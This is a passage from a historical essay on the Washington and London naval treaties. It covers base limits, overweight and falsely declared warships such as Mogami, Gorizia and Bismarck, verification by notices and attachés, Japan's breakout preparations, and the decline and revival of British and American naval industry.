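Costlow's view that arms control usually ratifies decisions already made fits the base ban in Article XIX better than the scrapping of the half-built battleships. Hughes gave up bases that the United States probably would not have built, and in return Japan accepted a lower ratio. Katō still gained something, because a signed promise was more reliable than a guess about how Congress would vote. The promise also let American planners stop counting on Guam.

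American planners were slow to adjust the war plan, however. The joint Army and Navy version of 1924 still had the fleet hurrying to Manila Bay. In October 1930 the General Board pointed out that the Army had only about 11,000 men in the Philippines and could not be expected to hold them, so the fleet might have to retake the islands when it arrived. Planners did not make capturing the Marshall and Caroline Islands the first stage of the advance until the mid-1930s.

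### Limits on ships and limits on bases

A limit on infrastructure, such as docks, fuel stores and airfields, reduces how many ships a navy can use in a given place. For operations far from home, this can have a larger effect than a limit on how many ships the navy has.

Suppose that a cruiser can spend 60 days away from base and travels at 15 knots, or 360 nautical miles a day. The Philippines are about 4,800 nautical miles from Hawaii and 1,500 from Guam. Her time on station would be:

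- from Hawaii: 60 − 2 × (4,800 / 360) ≈ 33 days
- from Guam: 60 − 2 × (1,500 / 360) ≈ 52 days

To keep ten cruisers on station at all times, the American navy would have needed eighteen if they worked from Hawaii, even without counting time in port. Eighteen was its whole allowance of heavy cruisers under the London treaty. From Guam it would have needed twelve, so a base there would have been worth about 55 per cent more cruisers for this task. By comparison, holding Japan to 60 per cent instead of 70 increased the American advantage in battleships by about 17 per cent.

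The lack of bases constrained American strategy more than the tonnage limits did. A few more battleships would not have let the fleet relieve the Philippines quickly if it had nowhere to repair them, and Congress was not even funding all the carriers and cruisers the treaties allowed. Article XIX was only partly responsible for the lack of bases, since Congress would probably have done little to develop Guam anyway.

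The limit on bases was also easier to get around lawfully than the limit on battleships, which had no permitted equivalent. A floating dock could do the same job as a banned dock on Guam. The treaty did not limit the number of floating docks the United States could have, but the country built only one between the signing in 1922 and the end of the limits in 1936.

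## Cheating, lawful evasion and honest error

Cheating means knowingly exceeding a limit, or declaring false figures, while the treaty is in force. Lawful evasion uses a gap in the treaty's text without breaking its terms. Building floating docks instead of a banned dock on Guam was an example. In an honest error, a navy exceeds a limit because its designers or shipyards miscalculated.

Most accusations of cheating under the naval treaties concern the weight of ships. Cheating is hard to tell from error because nobody knows a ship's exact weight until she is finished. Designers estimate the weight of the hull, engines, armour, guns and thousands of smaller items, and the shipyard spends several years building from those estimates. The builders then read the depth marks on the finished ship's bow and stern, use the hull drawings to calculate how much water she displaces, and subtract the fuel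 and anything else that standard displacement leaves out. If she is 700 tons too heavy, the navy can do little about it.

Designers could miss a ship's intended weight by a tenth, in either direction, without meaning to. The American cruiser *Pensacola* came out about 900 tons under the limit, and the carrier *Ranger* came out 700 tons over her design weight of 13,800. Japan designed the cruiser *Furutaka* at about 7,100 tons, but she finished nearly 1,000 tons heavier. Japan had nothing to gain from the extra weight, because the limit for a cruiser was 10,000 tons and there was no cap on total cruiser tonnage.

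Differences in bookkeeping mattered much less. Suppose that one navy counts 150 rounds for each of a cruiser's eight 8-inch guns and another counts 100. A shell and its charge weigh about 320 pounds, so the second navy saves

8 × 50 × 320 / 2,240 ≈ 57 tons.

Halving the Admiralty's allowance of 320 pounds per man would save another 50 tons on a crew of 700. Together, these savings equal about 1 per cent of a treaty cruiser's displacement.

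The 1922 treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States helps separate error from cheating. A navy had to report the standard displacement of a new capital ship or carrier when it laid her down and again when it completed her. The first figure could only be an estimate, but the second was supposed to be her real weight. An overweight ship could therefore start as an honest error and become cheating if her navy weighed her and still reported the design figure.

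### Notices instead of inspectors

None of the naval treaties set up an inspection body. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study of arms agreements between the wars, found no sign that the negotiators had considered one. They relied on good faith and on the traditional rule that if one party was found to have broken a treaty, the others were no longer bound by it.

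The 1922 treaty required the parties to notify one another of each new capital ship and carrier, including her draught (the depth of the hull below the waterline). It had no such requirement for cruisers, so Japan and Italy began most of their overweight ones without having to report their figures. The London treaty of 1930 extended the duty to most smaller warships, with notice due within a month of laying down and again within a month of completion. The 1936 treaty added engine power, speed, guns, torpedo tubes and aircraft to the required details, but neither Japan nor Italy signed it.

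Governments checked these notices through naval attachés (officers posted to their embassies), newspapers and secret intelligence. This worked well for tracking the number of ships, because a large warship spent years on a slipway, and attachés could count keels and attend launches. Scrapping was also easy to confirm, because a navy had to sink the ship, break her up or turn her into a target. The navy had six months to remove her guns and either her side armour or her engines.

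The press was less useful for checking tonnage, since it mostly printed what navies announced. Shipping Wonders of the World, a British magazine of the 1930s, reported that Italy's new battleships *Littorio* and *Vittorio Veneto* displaced 35,000 tons, but the finished ships displaced more than 40,000.

Hall writes that naval disarmament was simpler than other kinds because a ship "could be easily measured" and could not easily be hidden. That is true of her length, beam and guns, but not of her weight. The Italian heavy cruiser *Gorizia* was about 600 feet long and 67.5 feet wide. The area of such a hull at the waterline is roughly 70 per cent of a rectangle of that size, and 35 cubic feet of seawater weigh one ton. To sink one foot deeper, she had to take on about

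600 × 67.5 × 0.7 / 35 = 810 tons.

Military Wiki gives her standard displacement as 11,683 tons and her full load as 14,301. By these figures, her excess over the 10,000-ton limit made her float about two feet lower, and filling her with fuel and water lowered her by more than three feet. An attaché on the quay who noticed the two feet could not tell whether the cause was illegal armour or tanks two-thirds full.

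The lack of inspection also produced false alarms. Japan let no foreign naval observers and very few civilians visit the Pacific islands it held under a League of Nations mandate, and American officers became convinced that it was fortifying them. The officers had scorned inspection at first, but they gradually came to want it. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency reports that Japanese records did not support their suspicions.

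Its study also compares the naval treaties with the Versailles treaty of 1919. Germany often broke the Versailles treaty even though it gave the Allies inspectors inside the country, while the naval treaties had no inspectors and few recorded violations. The study attributes this difference to the Allies having imposed the Versailles treaty, whereas the powers negotiated the naval ones. This is plausible, but inspections also uncover violations, and nobody had the right to board a Japanese cruiser and check her displacement.

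### The figures

| Ship or class | Navy | Declared (tons) | Actual (tons) | Excess | Were the limits in force when she reached this weight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lexington*, *Saratoga* | United States | 33,000 | about 36,000 | 9% | Yes |
| *Nachi* and *Atago* classes | Japan | 10,000 | 11,000 to 13,000 | 10–30% | Partly |
| *Gorizia* | Italy | 10,000 | 11,683 | 17% | Yes |
| *Mogami* | Japan | 8,500 | about 11,200 | 32% | Yes |
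| *Kaga*, as rebuilt | Japan | 26,900 | about 37,600 | 40% | Yes |
| *Sōryū* | Japan | 10,050 | about 15,600 | 55% | No |
| *Littorio* | Italy | 35,000 | about 40,700 | 16% | No |
| *Bismarck* | Germany | 35,000 | about 41,000 | 17% | No |
| *King George V* | Britain | 35,000 | about 36,700 | 5% | No |

Most of the actual figures are later estimates and could be off by a few hundred tons. The range for the *Nachi* and *Atago* classes is wide because the estimates differ. Hall gives a reported excess of about 3,000 tons, while others put the ships at about 11,000 tons when new and near 13,000 only after Japan rebuilt them later in the 1930s.

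The battleship *King George V* had an ordinary overrun. Britain designed her to 35,000 tons, then went over by adding equipment as war approached. Italy and Germany also declared 35,000 tons for their battleships, but their overruns were three times as large.

### *Lexington* and the 3,000-ton clause

Article IX capped a converted carrier at 33,000 tons. American designers could have met that limit only by halving engine power, which would have made their carriers about seven knots slower. The U.S. Navy instead used a clause in the replacement rules that let navies add up to 3,000 tons to a ship for protection against air and submarine attack, and applied it to ships still under construction.

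The wording is against them. The clause opens, "No retained capital ships or aircraft carriers shall be reconstructed", and then allows the extra weight on "existing tonnage". *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were not on the list of ships that the United States could retain. They were unfinished hulls that it would otherwise have had to scrap, so completing them as carriers was not reconstruction. The treaty also rated every ship completed later at her standard displacement, which would include the weight of torpedo protection and deck armour.

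The navy's reading has some support. The clause does mention carriers, and the navy used the weight for the kind of protection the clause described. It could perhaps have finished each ship at 33,000 tons and added 3,000 tons of protection the following year, at greater cost and with the same result. On balance the reading looks wrong, but the case is much closer to a bad legal argument than to a false declaration, because the navy did not hide its reading. American official lists gave 33,000 tons with a note that the figure left out the protective allowance. Any other signatory could have objected, and none pressed the point.

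The argument mattered because, at 36,000 tons each, the pair would have used 72,000 tons of the American carrier allowance instead of 66,000. After *Ranger*, *Yorktown* and *Enterprise*, the navy would have had 8,900 tons left, too little for the 14,700-ton *Wasp*.

Japan could not have defended *Kaga* in the same way. It rebuilt her in 1934 and 1935 with a longer flight deck, bigger hangars and new engines. Her weight increased by much more than 3,000 tons, but Japan continued to declare 26,900 tons.

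### *Gorizia* in a British dock

*Gorizia* belonged to the four-ship *Zara* class, which Italy built after finding its first treaty cruisers fast but thinly armoured. Wikipedia's *Zara-class cruiser* gives the four ships' displacements as 11,326 to 11,712 tons. According to Trovestar, Italy could give them their heavy armour only by breaking the 10,000-ton limit.

A rough calculation supports this. On a typical British treaty cruiser, each inch of side armour weighed about 214 tons and each inch of deck about 429. The *Zara* class had 5.9 inches on the side and 2.8 on the deck, where many early treaty cruisers had about 2 inches and 1 inch. Over the same area, the difference would weigh

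3.9 × 214 + 1.8 × 429 ≈ 1,600 tons,

which is almost exactly *Gorizia*'s excess. All four ships exceeded the limit by more than 1,300 tons, so this was a choice and not a slip in one shipyard.

In August 1936, during the Spanish Civil War, aviation fuel exploded aboard *Gorizia* at Tangier and damaged her bow. She went to the nearest suitable dry dock, which was at Gibraltar, a British base. In dry dock, engineers can measure a ship's whole underwater hull, then calculate her weight from her depth marks if they know how much fuel she has on board. The British did this and found that she was well over 10,000 tons.

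Britain seems to have made no public protest about *Gorizia*'s weight. The Washington treaty had only four months left, and Britain hoped that Italy would join the treaty of March 1936, which it did in 1938. Relations between the two countries were also already bad after the Italian conquest of Abyssinia.

### What *Mogami* gained by a false figure

Japan declared the *Mogami* class at 8,500 tons, although its designers were working to about 9,500. The choice of figure makes sense in view of the London treaty, which left Japan roughly 51,000 tons for new light cruisers by the end of 1936:

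- at 8,500 tons each: 51,000 / 8,500 = 6 ships
- at 9,500 tons each: 51,000 / 9,500 ≈ 5.4 ships

Understating the weight let the navy plan six ships instead of five. As built, *Mogami* weighed about 11,200 tons, which also broke the 10,000-ton limit on a single cruiser. Japan knew the design weight when it declared a lower one, so the declaration was cheating. The additional 1,700 tons above the design weight were probably mostly a mistake, of the same kind that had made *Furutaka* too heavy. After the typhoon of 1935 the navy strengthened the class, which made the ships heavier still.

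Foreign experts had grounds for doubt before any of this came out. Nobody else could build an 8,500-ton ship that carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns and made more than 35 knots. A British naval constructor is supposed to have said that the Japanese were either building their ships out of cardboard or lying.

In 1939 and 1940 Japan replaced the fifteen guns on each *Mogami*-class cruiser with ten 8-inch ones, which the designers had left room for. This broke no treaty, because the limits had lapsed. Preparing for the change was probably lawful too, because the 1930 treaty classed a cruiser by the guns she carried, not those she was designed to take. The 1922 treaty had been stricter about other ships. It barred navies from preparing merchant ships in peacetime for conversion to warships, beyond strengthening decks for guns of up to 6 inches, and its definition of a carrier excluded any ship "designed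 and constructed" for heavier guns than the rules allowed. The *Mogami* class thus combined a false declaration, a design error and a lawful evasion. *Ryūjō* had also begun as a lawful evasion, in her case of the limit on total carrier tonnage.

### *Bismarck* and British suspicions

Germany was not a party to the Washington or London treaties. In June 1935 it promised Britain to limit its fleet to 35 per cent of the British one, and the two governments agreed to exchange information about their ships. A second agreement, in July 1937, bound Germany to the size limits of the 1936 London treaty, including 35,000 tons for a battleship. Germany had laid down *Bismarck* a year earlier and had told the British that she would displace 35,000 tons.

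Her published dimensions did not fit that weight very well. Reference books gave her as 792 feet long at the waterline and 118 feet wide, with a draught of 26 feet. A box of that size would displace 792 × 118 × 26 / 35 ≈ 69,400 tons. For the ship to weigh 35,000, her hull could fill only half of the box:

35,000 / 69,400 ≈ 0.50

Battleships of the time usually filled 55 to 60 per cent of theirs, which would put *Bismarck* at 38,000 tons or more even at her declared draught. In the standard condition she floated more than two feet deeper than that. British planners noticed that the declared draught was shallow for so large a ship, but took it as a sign that Germany meant to use her in the Baltic.

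Others at the Admiralty were less trusting. The Centre for Maritime Historical Studies lists a 1996 article by the historian Joseph Maiolo on the Admiralty's technical intelligence about the German navy, titled "I Believe the Hun is Cheating". His later work helps to explain why such suspicions changed so little. *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography* summarises Maiolo's 1998 book as arguing that Hitler ignored his naval staff's advice and so "played into hands of British", whose key figure was Admiral Chatfield, by then First Sea Lord. In Maiolo's account, the Admiralty wanted the agreements in order to steer Germany towards a conventional fleet of battleships and cruisers, which the Royal Navy knew how to fight. A German battleship 6,000 tons over the limit still fitted that aim, whereas a public accusation might have ended both the exchange of information and Germany's reason for building such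 a fleet.

*Disarmament in Perspective* concludes that Germany kept its naval agreements with Britain, and that the evidence did not support the charge at the Nuremberg trials that its capital ships had exceeded the agreed limits. This is hard to accept, because the prosecutors produced a German naval document showing that some battleships were 20 per cent heavier than Germany had told the British, and the ships' known weights match it fairly well. A better defence is that the parties raised the battleship limit to 45,000 tons in June 1938, so *Bismarck* was within it when Germany completed her in 1940, although the 35,000 tons Germany had declared was still false.

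### Planning for rivals who might cheat

Neither the General Board nor the Admiralty appears to have added a fixed margin to its plans to cover foreign cheating. Admiral Jones's yardstick for cruisers made no allowance for false declarations of tonnage. The Admiralty calculated its need for 70 cruisers in ships rather than tons, and attachés could count ships reliably.

The easiest margins to find are those that navies left to keep their own ships within the treaty limits. Britain's two new battleships of the 1920s, *Nelson* and *Rodney*, weighed about 33,500 tons, below the 35,000 allowed, and the American cruiser *Pensacola* was also underweight. American and British designers treated the limit as one they must not exceed, so their early ships came in under it, while early Japanese and Italian ships were over it.

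Accepting false figures could also be expensive. The US Navy answered *Mogami*'s fifteen guns with the *Brooklyn* class, which needed nearly 10,000 tons to carry what Japan said it had fitted into 8,500.

Governments relied mainly on escalator clauses to protect themselves against a rival's shipbuilding. These clauses let them exceed a limit after giving notice, and under the 1936 treaty they did not have to prove that anyone had broken a promise. In 1938 Japan, which was no longer bound by any limit, refused to say how large its new battleships were, so the United States, Britain and France used such a clause to raise their own limit on battleship size.

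A government had little to gain by accusing another of cheating. The Washington treaty let a party request a conference if its security had changed, or leave with two years' notice. Ending the treaty over a few thousand extra tons of cruiser would have freed Japan from the battleship ratio. The accuser might also have had to reveal how it knew, and the United States would have had to justify the tonnage of its own carrier *Lexington*.

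### How much the hidden tonnage mattered

Hall lists Japanese deception among the reasons why the treaties failed to end rivalry in numbers of ships. Japan had more to hide than any other signatory, so it is the best test of whether cheating changed the balance. Suppose that each of its eight largest heavy cruisers was a full 3,000 tons over, as in the reports that Hall cites. Add 2,700 tons for each of the two *Mogamis* in service by the end of 1936, and 10,700 for *Kaga*:

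24,000 + 5,400 + 10,700 = 40,100 tons

By then the United States had still not completed any of its new light cruisers, which left about 73,000 tons of that allowance empty. It had also left 54,500 tons of its carrier allowance unused:

73,000 + 54,500 = 127,500 tons

American underbuilding in these two classes therefore increased Japan's relative strength about three times as much as Japanese cheating did, even on a high estimate of the cheating.

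The effect was larger in heavy cruisers alone. The London treaty allowed Japan 108,400 tons and the United States 180,000, a ratio of 60 per cent. With 24,000 hidden tons, Japan would have had 74 per cent, more than the 70 per cent its admirals had demanded without success. If each overweight ship was only 1,000 tons over, the figure is 65 per cent. Either way, Japan had twelve heavy cruisers and the United States was allowed eighteen. The extra weight made each Japanese ship stronger or faster, but it did not let the fleet cover more places at once.

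Germany's false figures had even less effect on the naval balance before the war. When Hitler denounced the 1935 agreement in April 1939, *Bismarck* and her sister *Tirpitz* were unfinished, and Britain had fifteen capital ships. *Bismarck*'s size did matter in May 1941, when she sank *Hood* and the Royal Navy needed a large part of its strength to catch her, but a battleship that really displaced 35,000 tons would also have been dangerous to *Hood*, a battlecruiser completed in 1920.

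Italy gained little from the armour it had broken the treaty to fit. At Cape Matapan in March 1941, British battleships surprised *Zara* and *Fiume* at night and wrecked both within minutes, firing 15-inch shells at close range that six inches of steel could not have stopped. Destroyers sank a third ship of the class, *Pola*, before morning.

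## Breakout: preparing for the end of the limits

Japan gained less from hidden tonnage than it could hope to gain by leaving the treaties. A navy without limits can build whatever its country can pay for, and if it has prepared and its rivals have not, it will be ahead of them for a few years. Breakout is rapid building after a state leaves a treaty or the treaty lapses. It requires a legal exit, designs and hulls prepared in advance, and enough industrial capacity to turn them into ships.

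The head start a state gains by leaving a treaty depends on whether its rivals also prepare during the notice period. Suppose a battleship takes two years to design and four to build, and the treaty requires two years' notice. A state that designs its ship during the notice period can lay the keel the day the limits end and finish it four years later. A rival that does the same will finish at the same time, but one that waits for the limits to end before starting its design will be two years behind.

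### Notice and escalator clauses

The 1922 treaty required two years' notice to end it. Under the text printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, notice from one country ended the treaty for all five, and they had to hold a conference within a year of the notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for leaving the treaty at the end of 1936. The London treaty of 1930 needed no notice to expire.

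The drafters gave at least some thought to breakout. A party at war could suspend most of its obligations, but not the ban on turning condemned ships back into warships.

Escalator clauses let a party exceed particular limits without leaving the treaty. Under the 1930 treaty's clause, reproduced by NavWeaps, a party told the others how much extra tonnage it needed and could start adding it at once. The others could then add tonnage in proportion. The United States never invoked the clause, but because others did, it became entitled to another 20,270 tons of cruisers and 40,550 tons of destroyers.

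The 1936 treaty did not limit total tonnage, so its clause for exceeding the limits covered the size and guns of individual ships. A party had to consult the others for three months before using it. The United States and Britain gave notice at the end of March 1938 because of Japan's secrecy about its new battleships, so the battleship limit did not rise to 45,000 tons until 30 June. By then, Japan had been building a battleship of about 64,000 tons for almost eight months.

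### The quarrel inside the Japanese navy

Japanese naval officers had disagreed about the treaties since 1922. The treaty faction followed Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, who had accepted the 60 per cent ratio at Washington. He thought Japan would lose any building race with the United States. Maurer and Maurer quote him as saying that "it is a foregone conclusion that we are simply not up to it". On this view the treaty was a good bargain, because it held the Americans to a much smaller lead than they could afford.

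Katō Kanji, who was not related to Katō Tomosaburō, led the fleet faction. Dingman's history for the U.S. Naval Institute reports that he swore "war with America starts today!" when Japan accepted the ratio. Katō Tomosaburō died in 1923, and nobody of equal standing replaced him.

The London treaty brought the quarrel into the open. Members of the Japanese delegation came to blows over the treaty. In Tokyo the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, needed the emperor's support to overcome the naval staff. In November 1930 a gunman shot Hamaguchi, who died of the wound the following year. In 1933 and 1934 the navy retired several leading members of the treaty faction, among them Hori Teikichi, a close friend of Admiral Yamamoto.

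Japan now demanded a "common upper limit", meaning naval equality with the United States and Britain. Its admirals can hardly have expected to get it. Maurer and Maurer argue that the admirals had come to see American wealth as less of a danger because American politicians seemed unwilling to spend it on ships. That was a reasonable view of Congress in the early 1930s.

When the Japanese delegates walked out in January 1936, almost nobody in the West was alarmed. Dingman quotes the *Washington Post*, which found "no cause for excitement", and the *Los Angeles Times*, which wrote, "So now for a naval race!" American and British leaders were sure they would win such a race.

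### *Yamato*

In October 1934, two months before Japan gave notice, the naval staff asked its designers for a battleship with guns of about 18 inches. They produced a first design in March 1935 and more than twenty others over the next two years. This design work did not break the treaties, which banned only building or acquiring such a ship.

Japan could not expect to build more battleships than the United States, so the staff wanted individually stronger ships and hoped the Americans would be slow to copy them. The locks of the Panama Canal were 110 feet wide, and American battleships had to fit through them to move quickly between the Atlantic and the Pacific. The staff reasoned that a ship narrow enough for the canal could not carry 18-inch guns with armour to match. *Yamato*, the first of the new class, was almost 128 feet wide.

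The navy disguised her guns with an official name that made them sound like 16-inch weapons, and it hid part of her cost by asking parliament to fund destroyers that it did not intend to build.

Japan had done more than two years of design work on the battleship Yamato before the limits lapsed, and might have laid her down on the first day of 1937. However, the designers had planned to use diesel engines alongside steam turbines, and they changed to turbines alone when the diesels proved unreliable. Work on the hull began that November.

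| Battleship | Navy | Laid down | In service | Standard tons | Main guns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *King George V* | Britain | 1 January 1937 | December 1940 | about 36,700 | 10 of 14-inch |
| *North Carolina* | United States | 27 October 1937 | April 1941 | about 36,600 | 9 of 16-inch |
| *Yamato* | Japan | 4 November 1937 | December 1941 | about 64,000 | 9 of 18.1-inch |

Britain laid down *King George V* and her sister *Prince of Wales* on the first day that the treaties allowed, and even the Americans began *North Carolina* eight days before Japan began *Yamato*. Japan's preparations therefore gave it no head start. They did give it a bigger ship, but *Yamato* did not enter service until nine days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Dingman considers the whole *Yamato* class a waste of money that the navy could have spent on intelligence and protecting its merchant ships from submarines.

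### A battleship in storage

The London treaty required Japan to give up one of its ten capital ships, *Hiei*, but allowed the navy to keep her as a disarmed training ship. According to NavWeaps, Japan had to remove one of her four turrets, the main belt of side armour and the conning tower, and leave only enough boilers for 18 knots. The treaty barred training ships from combat. It was stricter about target ships, whose owners had to promise not to recondition them for war.

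The rules did not require Japan to destroy what it took off *Hiei*, and the navy stored her turret and armour at Kure. In late November 1936, with about five weeks of the treaty left, it put her into dock there. She returned to service in January 1940 as a 30-knot battleship with eight 14-inch guns. The work took more than three years, almost as long as building a new battleship, because the navy also lengthened her hull and replaced her engines, as it had on her sister ships. But it was far cheaper than building a new one. In December 1941 she was one of the two battleships that escorted the carriers to Pearl Harbor.

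Britain and the United States each had the same right to keep one ship. They kept *Iron Duke* and *Wyoming*, both older than *Hiei*, and never restored either to the battle line.

### Carriers in disguise

Japan had used almost all the carrier tonnage the treaties allowed it by the mid-1930s, so it built support ships that it could later turn into carriers. *Takasaki*, laid down in June 1935, was one of several fast tenders, ships that carry fuel, stores and spare parts for submarines or seaplanes. Her designers gave her a long, clear hull that could take a hangar and flight deck.

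Article XIV of the 1922 treaty prohibited preparations for conversion into warships only in merchant ships, so it did not cover naval tenders. The London treaty exempted support ships from its limits if they were designed for no more than 20 knots and had no armour, torpedoes or equipment for landing aircraft. A tender could meet these conditions and still have a hull suitable for a carrier. Like the *Mogami* cruisers, which had room for larger guns, the tenders were designed so that they could later be made into more powerful warships.

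Merchant ships followed in 1938, when the Japanese navy agreed to pay about 60 per cent of the cost of two large passenger liners. In return, the owners accepted a design with more speed, fuel and internal protection than they needed. Before 1937 this would have violated at least the purpose of Article XIV. The article's wording left some room for argument, since it referred to preparing a ship for "warlike armaments" and a hangar is not a weapon. The 1936 treaty, as reproduced on NavWeaps, repeated the ban in almost the same words, but Japan had not signed it.

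Two of the conversions show how much time the preparations saved:

- **Tender:** The navy began to convert *Takasaki* in January 1940 and commissioned her as the carrier *Zuihō* in late December, about 12 months later. She could carry about 30 aircraft.
- **Liner:** The navy bought the unfinished *Kashiwara Maru* in February 1941 and commissioned her as the carrier *Junyō* in May 1942, about 15 months later. She could carry about 50 aircraft.

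*Shōkaku*, which Japan designed and built as a carrier, took 44 months from keel laying to commissioning, though she was much faster than the conversions and carried over 70 aircraft. The conversions were quick by comparison, but slower than the navy had hoped. It had planned to convert a tender in about three months, so that it could add carriers at the start of a crisis. The tenders' diesel engines were poor, however, and replacing them with destroyer turbines took much longer.

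None of these ships took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. The converted ships were more useful for replacing losses than for giving Japan a head start. After Japan lost four large carriers at Midway in June 1942, *Junyō* and her sister *Hiyō* helped fill the gap.

### Fourteen inches or sixteen

Britain and the United States had to design their new battleships before they knew whether Japan would accept the 1936 treaty's 14-inch limit on battleship guns. The limit was to rise to 16 inches unless every Washington power had accepted it by 1 April 1937. A navy that chose 14-inch guns before then might have to face ships with heavier ones, but waiting for Japan's decision would delay its own ships.

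Britain wanted two ships in service by 1940. Heavy guns and their turrets took longer to make than any other part of a battleship, so the Admiralty had to choose a gun size in the autumn of 1935, about eighteen months before the deadline. It chose 14-inch guns, the size it was trying to persuade everyone else to accept. Japan's refusal put Britain "in a bind", according to Naval Gazing's *Lion and Vanguard*. The Admiralty could order new turrets and lose perhaps a year or more, or continue with guns that were now smaller than the limit. It built all five ships of the class with 14-inch guns.

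The US Navy planned to lay down its first ship, *North Carolina*, about ten months later. She was to have twelve 14-inch guns in three turrets of four, but the Navy designed her so that turrets with three 16-inch guns would fit in the same space. President Roosevelt did not want to be blamed for raising the limit and hesitated for some weeks after the deadline before approving the larger guns in July 1937.

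The difference in firepower was large. A British 14-inch shell weighed 1,590 pounds, and the heaviest American 16-inch shell weighed 2,700:

(9 × 2,700) / (10 × 1,590) ≈ 1.5

*North Carolina* could thus fire about 50 percent more weight of shell in one salvo than *King George V*. But the navy had designed her armour to resist 14-inch shells, and it was too late to thicken it much, so she was vulnerable to guns like her own. *King George V* had lighter guns but armour meant to resist 16-inch shells.

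Each choice suited the country that made it. Britain was at war by September 1939 and needed ships early. Both *King George V* and *Prince of Wales* fought *Bismarck* in May 1941, when a class delayed for 16-inch guns might still have been in the shipyards. The United States was at peace until December 1941 and could wait. The only significant drawback of keeping its option open was the mismatch between guns and armour.

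### Armour mills without battleships

Industry also limited how quickly a country could rearm. The building holiday took away most of the work that only specialist companies could do. A treaty cruiser carried about 1,000 tons of armour and *King George V* about 12,500, so the British Empire's thirteen 10,000-ton cruisers together needed roughly as much armour as one battleship.

The British government saw early that arms plants would stand idle but was slow to pay for their upkeep. In 1923 the Admiralty told Parliament that some plant for making heavy guns would be idle and that it was giving no specific grant to maintain it (Hansard, 1923). Two years later a member complained that companies had kept machinery idle since 1918 at the government's request while paying local taxes on it (Hansard, 1925). In 1926 another member said that the country had five armour plants, one of which could supply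 all the cruisers it might build before 1931, and asked whether the government would help to preserve the others. The First Lord of the Admiralty, William Bridgeman, replied that "the necessary steps have been completed" (Hansard, 1926).

They did not prevent a steep decline. *Planning and Profits* (Miller, 2015), a history of Britain's private naval arms industry, reproduces a government survey from March 1933 of twelve companies that had made arms in 1914. Three had closed and another had merged into Vickers, the only one still able to take large orders of every kind and the only British company making turrets for heavy guns. Guns and turrets could account for 40 per cent of a warship's cost, so a delay at Vickers could hold up the whole fleet.

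The decline hit some cities particularly hard. One was Sheffield, where four steel companies had supplied armour, shells and gun forgings mainly to navies (*Continuity and Change in the Sheffield Armaments Industry 1919-1930*). Clyde warship builders had expanded before 1914 and could not find enough other work for their yards. Peebles (1986), in *Warship Building on the Clyde*, names the shortage of naval orders as the main cause of their financial trouble.

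In 1926 the surviving British warship builders formed a secret cartel, the Warshipbuilders' Committee, which shared out orders and fixed prices. Miller thinks that without its profits many more yards might have closed before rearmament. The navy paid too much for its ships, but some of the money preserved capacity that the government had been unwilling to support openly.

The lost capacity slowed rearmament. In the spring of 1936 Lord Weir, an industrialist who advised the government, reported that the shipyards had few empty slips and were close to running out of skilled workers. Miller's later book, also called *Planning and Profits*, describes severe shortages of large guns and armour plate in 1937. A committee of ministers agreed in 1936 that buying finished munitions abroad would be very bad policy, but the Admiralty soon ordered thousands of tons of armour from Czechoslovakia.

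The treaties contributed to Britain's industrial shortages by removing battleship orders, but they still allowed governments to pay for idle plant, train workers or place small orders to preserve skills. Miller mostly blames the Cabinet, whose committees identified the shortages between 1932 and 1935 while ministers put off acting on their advice. Similarly, according to a British official history on ibiblio, industrial limits looked insuperable in 1935 mainly because the government was "not yet concerned with war". The government overcame many of these limits in 1939 and 1940.

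The United States also lost capacity. William Cramp & Sons of Philadelphia, one of the country's oldest builders of large warships, closed its yard from 1927 until 1940. Japan did more to keep its heavy industry busy. It rebuilt its old battleships, some of them twice, and did much of the work in navy yards. For *Yamato* it deepened the building dock at Kure, and Mitsubishi strengthened a slipway at Nagasaki for her sister *Musashi*.

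### Congress gives permission, then money

American rearmament began before Japan left the treaties, but for several years it aimed only to build the ships that the treaties allowed. According to a 1938 survey of shipbuilding laws for the U.S. Naval Institute, one reason it was slow was that Congress had since 1921 required one law to authorise a ship and another to pay for her. Authorisation took eleven steps and could take years, and the navy then had to repeat most of those steps to get the money.

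The Vinson-Trammell Act of March 1934 shortened the process by giving the navy standing permission to build up to treaty strength and replace ageing ships. After that, the navy only had to ask for money. Congress did not grant all of it. By mid-1938 it had funded, or was about to fund, 90 of the 141 ships that the act had authorised so far. Altogether it had provided for 69 per cent of the tonnage that the old treaties and their escalator clause permitted. At that pace the navy would have laid down the last of the authorised ships in the financial year 1946, almost a decade after the limits expired.

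Two later rounds of legislation went beyond the old totals:

- **May 1938:** Congress raised the authorised size of the fleet by about a fifth.
- **June and July 1940:** Congress added about 11 per cent in June, as France was collapsing, and then 1,325,000 tons in July. The July addition alone was larger than the 1,186,200 tons that the treaties had allowed the United States for all its battleships, carriers, cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

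*An Analysis of the Causal Factors Behind the United States Navy's Warship-Building* (Barrett, 2005) divides the programme into three periods. Until the end of 1937, Roosevelt built warships largely to create jobs. From 1938 the threat of war mattered more, and after the fall of France military need overrode concern about cost. Congress paid for 586 warships between 1933 and the attack on Pearl Harbor. On the day of the attack, the navy had 343 in commission and 344 under construction.

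None of these periods began when Japan left the treaties. Japan gave notice in 1934 and walked out in 1936, which gave Congress plenty of warning, but Congress made its greatest effort only after Germany had defeated France.

### The window of 1941

Maurer and Maurer argue that this slow response helped bring on the war. After Japan left, Roosevelt restrained American building for a time to try to draw it back into negotiations. Japan used those years to get ahead. When the United States then ordered a fleet that Japan could never match, Japanese leaders saw a "window of opportunity" to attack before the new ships were ready.

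Japan's forecasts fit this argument. In late 1941 its naval planners put the fleet at about 70 per cent of American strength, the ratio the navy had wanted since 1907. They expected the ratio to fall to 65 per cent in 1942, 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944. Katō Tomosaburō had been right that Japan would do worse in an open race than under the treaties, but for about a year its position would be the best it had ever been.

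The window depended on oil as well as ships. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil, and the navy had stocks for less than two years of fighting. Even with a more favourable forecast, Japanese leaders would have been under pressure to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies soon or give up their war in China.

The treaties also did not cause most of the delay in American building, because the United States had stayed far below its limits in carriers, cruisers, destroyers and submarines for most of the period. Carriers are the clearest case. The cap on total tonnage expired at the end of 1936, but Congress did not authorise more carrier tonnage until May 1938. The navy laid down *Hornet* in September 1939 and *Essex*, the first of the large wartime class, in April 1941, more than four years after the cap ended.

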